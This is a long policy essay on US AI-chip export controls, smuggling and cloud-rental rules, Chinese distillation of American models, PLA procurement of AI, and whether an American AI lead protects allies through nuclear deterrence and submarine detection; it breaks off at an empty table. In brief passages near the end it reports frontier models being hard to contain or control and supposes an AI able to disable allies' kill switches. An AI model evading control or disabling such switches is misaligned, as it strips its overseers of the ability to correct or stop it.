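Estimates of how many restricted chips have reached China are rough. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be around a million H100s, Nvidia's best chip of 2023, each of which uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server. C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, looked at Chinese procurement contracts and found far fewer. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that universities and research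 institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, often through resellers and inside large mixed orders. The two findings are compatible, because smugglers' largest customers don't publish their contracts and C4ADS shows how some chips get through without trying to estimate the total.

### Rented computing

Chinese companies have also used restricted chips without bringing them to China. INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent arranged to use 15,000 through a Japanese company, Datasection, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The provider can end the rental at any time, but any model the customer has already trained is a file it can copy to China.

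On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, introduced a rule to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a control on the chips, which is more accurate than some reports that it treats remote access as an export. Anyone who exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. This lets BIS regulate cloud rental without first having to establish that a cloud service is an export.

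A large amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800 by Nvidia's figures, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 Blackwells would total about 45 times the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

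The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they report monthly. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that Commerce may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. According to the BIS announcement (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual.

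The rule suggests that some earlier rentals were unlawful, a position the law firm Morrison Foerster calls contestable. BIS had said in May that a Chinese-owned company needs a licence for these chips even in Singapore or the Emirates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But that guidance concerned companies that receive chips, not those that rent them. Industry groups and foreign governments are resisting the Remote Access Security Act, the House bill that would give the Commerce Department explicit power over cloud access, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports.

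### Open weights

An open-weight release gives a rival more than a chip sale does, because the rival gets a model that someone else has already paid to train. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could not enforce them on anyone who had already downloaded the model.

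ChatBIT was a modest tool, trained on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which is very little for a language model. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. PLA researchers were able to adapt an American model, but this case does not prove that the PLA gained much by doing so.

Such a system can combine American and Chinese technology. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100s to run DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. DeepSeek made its 70B model by training Llama, an American model, on the outputs of a larger DeepSeek model. If the laboratory got what it asked for, it ran an American model improved by a Chinese company on American chips.

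*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that keeping a model's weights secret would do little good, since attackers can copy its behaviour or extract its training data through ordinary queries. It also points out that commercial models contain personal data that could help an army find people to target. It suggests that armed forces may need to keep their AI entirely separate from commercial models, the opposite of what the Pentagon is doing.

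The argument about queries is partly right, but a copy made through queries is usually worse than the original, and a developer can make copying slow and expensive. A simpler reason to doubt that banning American open-weight releases would help now is that the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the PLA would lose little.

### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". They send the teacher a large number of questions, save the answers, and then adjust the student to make those answers more probable. With N questions, training reduces

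L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gives the same answer. The student's developers never need the teacher's weights, only the text that any customer receives. The answers are especially useful if they include the teacher's reasoning, which is one reason American companies now hide most of it.

*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that produced a capable model for $600. That price is misleading on its own because it covers only the last step. The Stanford team started from Llama, whose training had cost about $82,000. A rival that distils a frontier model also needs a good model of its own to start from.

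On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is legal in itself, and developers everywhere use it to make small versions of their own models, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July.

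People who know the subject disagree about how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Elbaum calls it a major driver and notes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%.

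The few public numbers are not enough to show how much imitation helped Chinese laboratories. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three of them had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of those exchanges, less than 1%. Unless DeepSeek also copied other models or Anthropic missed most of its accounts, imitation cannot explain much of its success. In July's hacking tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the gap was also much wider than 2.7%. Perhaps models learn the style of a good answer through imitation more easily than the ability to carry out a long attack, but a shortage of chips could also explain the wider gap.

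Elbaum wants the Pentagon to have exclusive use of breakthrough models for a time before public release. This would delay distillation, but unless allies were included, it would delay their access too.

### Research and theft

AI researchers publish most of their methods, and Chinese researchers study and work in American and European laboratories. Governments can refuse a visa or a grant, but anyone can read a published paper. Allies also gain from this exchange, since Western developers have adopted techniques from DeepSeek's papers. But C4ADS found that universities cited their academic status to justify importing restricted chips while obscuring their links to the military.

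Theft can give a rival what a company would never sell or publish. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the computers the company uses to train its AI. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer. This also concerns the United States, because fast memory is one of the parts that Chinese AI chips lack. A rival that stole the weights of a frontier model would get all of its abilities at once, but would still need enough chips to run it for thousands of users.

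### What the PLA asks for

Most public evidence on the Chinese military's use of AI comes from its purchasing notices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has collected thousands of them.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Almost three-quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. However, state-owned companies and research institutes with defence ties made up 11 of the 15 biggest winners. Private firms are giving the PLA more suppliers to choose from, but they have not replaced the old ones.

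The contracts were small, averaging about $256,000 across the 2,090 notices that gave a value, which totaled $535.5 million. The number of notices between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20% (the paper gives 16%).

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers an earlier stage of procurement, using more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. The PLA wanted software to help commanders choose targets, detect ships and submarines, jam satellite signals and make deepfakes. One request was for a system to control over 80 aircraft at once from more than 200 miles away. Many required a finished product within three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. Some requests were for Nvidia and AMD chips, and some were for DeepSeek models.

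DeepSeek also appears often in other collections of procurement documents. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents from six months of 2025 for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, saw a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioning DeepSeek and only one mentioning Qwen. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had found.

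*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) gives more detail about what the PLA wanted DeepSeek for. One unit wanted it for translation, document writing and flight-path analysis. Another wanted to connect it to a training range for cyberattacks, and a third to systems for "psychological attack". The paper also reports hundreds of PLA requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Parts of the PLA therefore wanted American chips, even though Huang has said it "simply can't rely" on them. Many other notices require Chinese technology.

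The requests and awards show what units wanted and what suppliers agreed to provide. As CSET says, they do not show whether the systems arrived, worked or reached combat units. The sample leaves out everything classified, which probably includes the most important projects, so it may understate the PLA's abilities and overstate the share of PLA work that goes to civilian firms. The requests are also hard for outsiders to check because they are no longer online and CSET withholds the references.

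Even so, the documents are good evidence for the narrow claim that the PLA tries to use whatever China's commercial AI industry produces. Anything that helps that industry may therefore help the PLA.

### Who earns and who is exposed

The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China imposes a security risk on Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which are much nearer than America is to the Chinese forces that might benefit. Some of their companies profit, since Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and South Korea's SK Hynix supplies memory for them. But TSMC's profits will not make up for the harm to Taiwan's defence if better Chinese sensors keep American ships away.

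Several of the PLA's requests concern these countries directly. Software that finds American ships and submarines would make it harder for the United States to come to their aid. One request for encryption testing mentioned "MISTY", probably a standard that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want to read old encrypted material as well as new.

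Allies' trade with China also creates risks for the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The Netherlands has never allowed it to sell those machines to China, but ASML sells older ones there, and China provided more than a third of its revenue in 2024. Japan's Tokyo Electron depended on China at least as heavily. Chinese factories have used older foreign machines to make advanced chips for Huawei, though more slowly and with more waste than TSMC would. Samsung sold China the fast memory that AI chips need until the United States restricted those sales in December 2024.

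BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced those restrictions and extended American control to some chipmaking equipment from other countries. It exempted countries with similar controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, which gave allies a reason to write their own rules and avoid American jurisdiction. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes several pending bills, including the MATCH Act, which aims to bring allied controls closer to America's.

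The United States worries that chips or know-how will pass through its Gulf partners to China. The Emirati company G42 used Huawei equipment until it removed it under American pressure, around the time of a $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft in 2024. The Datasection deal raised a similar problem in Japan, a treaty ally. A Japanese company would have earned rent while Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, trained its models. Tencent disputes the listing.

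American requests for restraint are harder for allies to accept when Washington allows chip sales to China. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says that reopening H200 sales in January 2026 while Congress moved against cloud rental sent mixed signals. A Dutch minister could fairly ask why ASML should give up a sale to slow China down when Nvidia is allowed to sell chips there.

### Do tighter controls work?

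McFaul and Bresnick think that limits on computing would slow the PLA by slowing the companies whose models it uses. This is more convincing than the idea of keeping chips out of military hands altogether. The 16 H100s that the laboratory wanted fill only two servers, which fit in one cabinet, and renting them out would fall far below the new rule's threshold. Controls can therefore hardly stop an army from running a good model, but they can make it harder for a commercial laboratory to train the next one.

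A common objection is that export controls hand the Chinese market to Chinese manufacturers. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls may help Huawei and Cambricon in a way that subsidies never could. This objection is weaker if China would build up its own industry even without the controls.

Suppose that a rival's own factories provide 20 units of computing a year, and it can buy 50 more abroad. Controls stop the purchases, but smugglers still bring in 15. With a protected market, the rival's own output grows by 40% a year. If foreign chips stay on sale, it might grow by only 20%, or it might still grow by 40%. (All these numbers are invented.)

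| Years from now | Sales, own output grows 20% | Sales, own output grows 40% | Controls, own output grows 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 35 |
| 2 | 79 | 89 | 54 |
| 4 | 91 | 127 | 92 |
| 6 | 110 | 201 | 166 |

Controls help for four years and then backfire if foreign sales hold back the rival's own industry. If the rival is determined to replace foreign chips even when it can buy them, controls leave it 35 units worse off every year. The evidence better supports the second case, because Beijing has told its AI laboratories to limit their use of foreign chips even while Washington was willing to sell some. But Huawei surely learns faster with more orders, so the actual effect is probably between the two columns.

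Chinese chipmakers are also still far behind. Epoch AI estimated on 6 November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. One site is a poor measure of a whole country, particularly if a million smuggled chips are spread across other sites, but it suggests that Chinese chipmakers had not caught up after four years of controls.

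How fast China catches up depends heavily on the Netherlands and Japan, which make machines China needs to produce its own replacements for Nvidia's chips. Selling China the machines while withholding the chips would be the worst combination for the allies, because it would give China both the motive and the means to become independent.

Smuggling weakens controls but doesn't make them useless. In the example, it returns 15 of the 50 lost units, and real smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support. Better tracking could reduce smuggling. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) looks at location verification, which checks roughly where a chip is. One method measures how quickly the chip replies to a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds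 is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply that quickly, but a thief who extracted its secret key could use it to reply from closer to the server.

The cost to allies is the hardest objection to answer. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, though some of it may return. The harm to companies that lose sales is definite, but the security gain is uncertain and shared by every ally, including those that gave up nothing. Each government would therefore prefer that the others impose the restrictions.

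The effect of refusing a sale also depends on who else could make it. The Netherlands can deny China extreme-ultraviolet machines on its own because nobody else makes them. If it stopped selling a tool that a Japanese company also makes, China would buy the Japanese one, and the Dutch would lose the revenue without making anyone safer.

Allies may also reasonably want different policies because they expect danger at different times. In the table's first case, controls weaken the rival for four years and strengthen it afterwards. A government in Taipei that fears an invasion within four years should want controls, while one in The Hague that is more worried about the 2030s might not, even if it accepts every number in the table.

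## Whether one ally's AI lead protects the others

The usual reason for asking allies to give up sales to China is that they are safer if the United States stays ahead in AI. This is probably true if the lead is modest, but the claim becomes harder to defend as the lead grows, because a protector that can defeat every rival alone needs its allies less.

### The case for protection

Dario Amodei of Anthropic hopes that democracies will become strong enough to resist autocracies and turn their lead in AI into a lasting advantage, which he calls an "eternal 1991". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that once an American victory is certain, Washington could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for limits on dangerous AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects these statements and notes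 that people with such views rarely predict with confidence that the democracies will win.

One ally's AI lead could benefit the others even if it falls far short of securing a victory. Better software helps the protecting ally find targets sooner and lose fewer aircraft, which gives attackers more to fear. The other allies also benefit directly from shared systems, such as NATO's Maven, and from warnings about attacks. And if the United States fell behind, China might lead instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime" with great leverage abroad. Governments such as Japan's and Poland's would probably prefer an American lead to that.

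The evidence that one ally's military strength protects the others mostly predates modern AI. Rühle (2026) argues in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* that American nuclear guarantees reduce allies' interest in building their own nuclear weapons when matching forces back those guarantees. Japan and South Korea have lived beside hostile nuclear powers for years without building any, so they presumably see some value in the guarantee. The war with Iran is less encouraging, since American strength did not stop Iran from hitting the Gulf states that hosted American forces.

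### Decisive strategic advantage

According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can get its way by every means of power and keep that position indefinitely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says this would replace international anarchy, in which no state rules the others, with hierarchy.

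The usual account of how AI could produce such an advantage begins with AI systems taking over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, with 10,000 copies running at once. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, one year would bring a decade's worth. If a rival reached this point six months after the leader, the leader would by then have made as much further progress as used to take five years.

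Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck a rival's power grid and other infrastructure through a cyberattack, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the state had a "strategic monopoly", the rival could not retaliate even with nuclear weapons.

For allies, the argument against such a lead has four premises:

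1. A strong state keeps its promises to weaker ones partly because it needs something from them, or expects to.
2. A state with a decisive advantage could defend itself and equip its forces without them.
3. Its allies could then neither reward it for keeping a promise nor punish it for breaking one.
4. Its leaders will sometimes want something that belongs to an ally.

If all of these are true, the allies' safety depends on the goodwill of whoever governs the leading state. In an interview presented by Reed, Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht suggests that a dominant power might want a country's land, a military base or a resource. Similarly, in January 2025 Trump declined to rule out using force to acquire Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, a NATO member.

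Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling" them. Much of their reasoning also applies to allies. A government's behaviour while others can still constrain it is weak evidence of what it will do when they cannot. Its leaders may also change, or change their minds. A public promise is normally credible because breaking it damages a state's reputation, but a dominant state may care less about its reputation. Spending money to show good intentions doesn't help much, since a state that planned to exploit its advantage would spend the money too.

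They see more promise in assets that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word, and in AI systems that would refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and outsiders would struggle to rule out a secret model without the restriction. The other side is easier to reassure if it doubts that a decisive advantage is possible or expects any such advantage to be temporary. Allies also have decades of experience with American governments, though an election can change the type of government.

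The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 until 1949, and in 1949 it founded NATO with its weaker partners instead of dictating terms to them. But it still needed those partners, because most of its bombers could not reach Moscow from American soil and the Soviet army in Europe was much larger than its own. The episode shows that a very strong democracy can treat its allies well, but not whether it would still do so if it no longer needed them.

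An ally that wants a promise of protection or access may have a better chance of getting it before the AI race is won. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that the United States and China could both gain by agreeing now to share the results of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything). Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share. The ally's position is similar, except that it has no chance of winning the race itself.

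### Attack or sabotage before the lead is complete

A rival may sabotage a country's AI projects to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it would, because such an advantage would threaten the rival's survival, the rival could see it coming, and AI projects are much easier to damage than to protect. Since both sides know this, they argue, neither should try for a monopoly. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

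They describe increasingly serious actions a state could take against a rival's AI developer. It could begin by spying on the developer's staff, then steal its models or secretly corrupt their training. It could then launch open cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them, then fire missiles, and finally start a wider war. They think missiles are probably unnecessary. Putting a data centre deep underground would protect it from some of these attacks, but it would take three to five times as long to build and insiders could still sabotage it.

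Allies are exposed because they host much of the industry. Hendrycks and colleagues mention insiders who could tamper with chip factories, and the most advanced factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. American companies also have data centres in many allied countries, including Gulf states, where Iran has already attacked some of them. A rival might prefer such targets because damaging a factory abroad is less likely to provoke American retaliation than bombing a site in the United States.

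A rival's choice of target depends on how much time it thinks it has. Wrecking a chip factory reduces next year's supply but leaves every installed chip working. That makes sense if the rival fears the leading ally will gain a decisive advantage in five years, but makes little sense if it expects this in three months. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists supply-chain disruption among a lagging state's options and adds that interventions work only if they come early. The allies that make the chips might therefore face attack years before the lead gives them much extra protection.

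It is far from certain that a rival would act. Patell and Guest note that estimates of the likelihood of preventive war vary enormously, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The logic of MAIM also has a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues say that sabotage is easier to hide because training runs often go wrong by themselves. But if the leader mistakes an attack for a software bug, it will not take the attack as a warning to stop. To deter the leader, a rival has to reveal what it can do, and the leader can then fix the vulnerability.

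If MAIM did work, allies would benefit because no state would reach a decisive advantage, so the United States would still need its partners. But a rival would want to sabotage the allies' factories.

### Submarines, missiles and nuclear promises

Extended deterrence is a promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. That promise has always been hard to believe. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites Charles de Gaulle's question of whether the United States would really "trade New York for Paris".

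Let V be what the protector loses if the ally falls, H the harm of a nuclear attack on its own cities, and p the chance that defending the ally leads to one. On a cold calculation, the protector should fight only if

p·H < V, or p < V / H

If losing its own cities would be 100 times worse for the United States than losing an ally, defending the ally is worth the risk only if the chance of losing those cities is below 1%. AI could lower that chance by helping the United States destroy a rival's weapons before they are launched, which would make its promise to defend South Korea or Poland easier to believe. The promise would become less credible if the rival gained the same ability against American forces.

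Nuclear powers guard against this with a "second-strike capability", meaning weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say an attacker could defeat it by destroying all the weapons at once, disabling the command network, or shooting down the missiles. Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and a modern submarine can be quieter than the waves and ships around it. AI might find submarines by combining faint signals, such as sounds from thousands of sensors, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the local magnetic field, and wakes that satellite radar picks up. Pimpale adds that satellite lasers might reveal a submarine 200 metres down in clear weather, and that underwater drones could follow it.

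Missile launchers on trucks are easier to see, but they move. Suppose that a launcher drives off at v kilometres a minute after a satellite spots it, and the first warheads arrive T minutes later. It could be anywhere within a circle of radius vT. If each warhead destroys vehicles within R kilometres, covering the circle takes roughly

N = (vT / R)²

warheads. With invented values of v = 1 and R = 5:

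| Situation | T (minutes) | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts need 30 minutes, and the missile flies for 30 | 60 | 144 |
| AI needs 1 minute, and the missile flies for 30 | 31 | 38 |
| AI needs 1 minute, and a missile from a nearby submarine flies for 10 | 11 | 5 |
| The same, but the launcher drives twice as fast | 11 | 19 |

The circle overstates the area where the launcher could be, because the launcher has to stay on roads. Still, AI makes a large difference here, and so do cheap countermeasures. A faster truck quadruples the number of warheads needed, and four convincing decoys for every real launcher would multiply it by five. Lalwani also mentions netting over roads and attacks on the satellites.

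Most specialists doubt that AI will expose submarines soon. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) found that, among the technologies people worry about, AI helps only with passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, and that the gains are gradual. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Navies can use new sensors more easily to protect their own submarines near home than to hunt others far away. They can also jam hostile sensors or confuse them with recordings of submarines.

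Others look further ahead or expect faster change. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), which looked ahead to the 2050s, warned that hiding missile submarines might become impossible. The head of Canada's navy, Vice-Admiral Angus Topshee, has predicted that the oceans will become "effectively transparent", according to the Australian Naval Institute's *UK responds to Canadian submarine warning*. But a witness told the British House of Commons that although layered sensors had once revealed everything in a small area of coastal water, nobody could do this across an ocean.

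On the present evidence the sceptics have the better case, mainly because an attacker needs near-perfect success. Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single boat could be catastrophic. Missile defence could not stop the missiles that survived either. An American system discussed in the same interview might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. This suggests that an AI lead could help allies most against North Korea, which has a small arsenal and a limited road network. Japan and South Korea could benefit from better tracking long before it threatened China's deterrent.

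### Britain and France

A small nuclear force has less room for error. According to Janes, Britain can launch its nuclear weapons only from submarines and keeps one of its four boats on patrol at all times. France relies mainly on submarines but also has air-launched missiles. Neither has mobile launchers on land.

If a rival had an independent chance s of tracking each submarine, its chance of tracking all n boats at sea would be sⁿ. With s at 50%, that chance would be 50% for one British boat, 25% for two, and about 0.4% for eight American boats. The real chance of tracking several boats is probably higher than this formula gives, because a method that finds one quiet submarine will probably find others.

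Stefanick's forecast does not cover the British and French fleets, but some of its reasoning applies to them. Russian forces searching near the submarines' bases on the Atlantic coast would be in waters that NATO watches closely. Destroying London would not necessarily prevent retaliation, because each British submarine carries a "letter of last resort" with the prime minister's instructions. Russian missile defences may be the more immediate problem. In February 2026 an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Russia's new air defences could soon intercept UK nuclear missiles* (2026) was unsure whether enough British missiles would get through.

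Other Europeans have a growing interest in these forces. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* describes a July 2025 pledge by Britain and France to cooperate more closely on nuclear matters, and a "forward deterrence" strategy Macron announced in March 2026, which includes cooperation with France's neighbours. Both could make up for some lost confidence in the United States.

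An American lead in AI could unintentionally put Britain's nuclear-armed submarines at risk. If the United States uses AI to hunt Russian submarines, Russia has more reason to develop similar methods or steal them. America's larger fleet could survive the loss of a few boats, but Britain might have only one at sea.

### AI in warning and command

American warning systems are supposed to detect attacks on allies as well as on the United States, as the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop agreed that AI was already in parts of the nuclear command system, mainly early warning and signals processing (FAS, 2025). Allies could benefit, since faster analysis of radar and satellite data would give a president more time to think.

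Allies also have reason to worry. A warning program that checks its sensors every second and is wrong once in ten million checks would raise about three false alarms a year. Officers would probably catch them, but an ally cannot test how reliably they would do so, and a mistaken launch could bring retaliation against American bases on its territory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the Pentagon plans to link nuclear command to its joint command network, a version of which includes key allies. The more closely the networks are connected, the more an error or intrusion in one country matters to the others, though the plan does not mean that a Dutch radar will feed directly into a nuclear decision.

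Automation could make nuclear promises more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to intervene. Explicit nuclear threats were more convincing than vague ones. There was also some inconsistent evidence that threats worked better if an automated system would carry them out. Members of the public thought such a system was more likely to cause an accident, but the politicians did not.

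By the same logic, an automated American response would make the guarantee to Estonia more credible, because no president could have second thoughts. It would also remove Estonia's chance to ask for restraint. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that people will stay in control, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would honour such assurances.

### The size of the lead

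Most arguments against an American lead depend on the lead becoming very large, and the public evidence for that is mixed. In July's hacking tests, the best Chinese open-weight model got about halfway through an attack that the leading American models nearly finished, which is a useful lead but far from dominance. The gap in computing power looks bigger, judging by the two countries' largest data centres.

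Comparisons of public models may also understate the lead. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did so, allies would not know how far ahead their protector was and would have no access to the most powerful models. But Axios also reported that the companies had found the models hard to contain or control, so the protector might not be able to rely on them in a war.

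Whether the lead will compound is also unclear. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code without significantly speeding up its overall progress, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a company leader, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but neither describes AI research running without people. Spying and distillation could also shorten a lead, since a six-month advantage is worth little if a rival can steal the model within a month.

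### Turning a lead into military power

A country needs more than a better AI model to sink an enemy's submarines. According to Black, talent, data and regulation also help decide how well a country competes. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace one supplier, and building weapons takes much longer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. Slow construction delays any country that wants a decisive advantage, but it also prevents a country from quickly replacing a deterrent that suddenly becomes vulnerable.

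Pimpale thinks AI could remove much of this delay. By the mid-2030s, AI might cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses. If AI reduced the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the attacker had no such help, the defender would win.

The article's figures do not support a tenfold cost cut very well. At two American rocket companies, research makes up 28 to 48% of spending and administration 21 to 22%. Most of the rest goes on making and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for free, 31 to 51% of the companies' present costs would remain. The $10 million interceptor would then cost at least $3.1 million, three times as much as the missile. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to eliminate between two-thirds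 and four-fifths of the production costs. Some of those costs are for office work, and Pimpale expects bigger savings in defence, where secrecy and paperwork add to the price, but much of the spending on metal and fuel would remain.

### What the leader needs from its allies

The United States cannot yet build frontier AI alone, so the premise that the leader no longer needs its allies is false today. It depends on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC's factories in Taiwan and memory chips from South Korea. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in this supply chain have only one to three companies. By contrast, each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

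Supplying chips or chipmaking machines does not necessarily give allies leverage they can easily use against Washington. ASML's machines contain important American parts, and American export rules cover some foreign equipment, although ORF Middle East says the United States cannot regulate ASML directly and must rely on partnership. Taiwan could hardly refuse to sell chips to the country it expects to help defend it. Most European countries have no company like ASML, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* concludes that Europe as a whole has only limited leverage.

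An embargo would also work slowly. If America's stock of AI chips was going to double in a year, a complete embargo would leave it at the end of that year with half the computing power it had expected, but no less than it had at the start. That would be a serious loss in a close race with China, but the embargo would come too late if the United States already had a decisive advantage.

Forethought considers a bargain in which allies supply chips in return for access to frontier AI. It sees the same timing problem, because the United States might no longer need allied support once it had superintelligence. It suggests giving allies kill switches that could destroy American data centres if Washington broke the deal. Few presidents would agree to this, and an AI capable of world dominance might well find a way to disable the switches.

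Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make advanced chips at home, so that a war over Taiwan could not cut off its supply. This is sensible for Washington, and the other allies would benefit if their protector could keep fighting. But the United States would have one less reason to defend Taiwan.

Allies also provide useful locations, which are harder to replace. Russian and Chinese missile submarines sail from bases fairly close to American allies, as Stefanick points out, so those allies can help watch them leave. Norway and Japan would still be useful for this even if every chip factory moved to the United States. They would lose that value only if AI could track submarines across the open ocean without nearby bases and sensors, which Sanchez and Stefanick both think unlikely for decades.

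## What allied states can do to reduce the risk

Allies with chip factories or well-placed ports can use them to bargain with Washington, but a promise of access cannot replace a backup system. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access, run some models on their own hardware, keep open-weight models in reserve, share computing with their neighbours, train people and fix ordinary security failings. They advise most states not to try to train a frontier model.

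The table uses their rough cost estimates where they give any.

| Option | What it protects against | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
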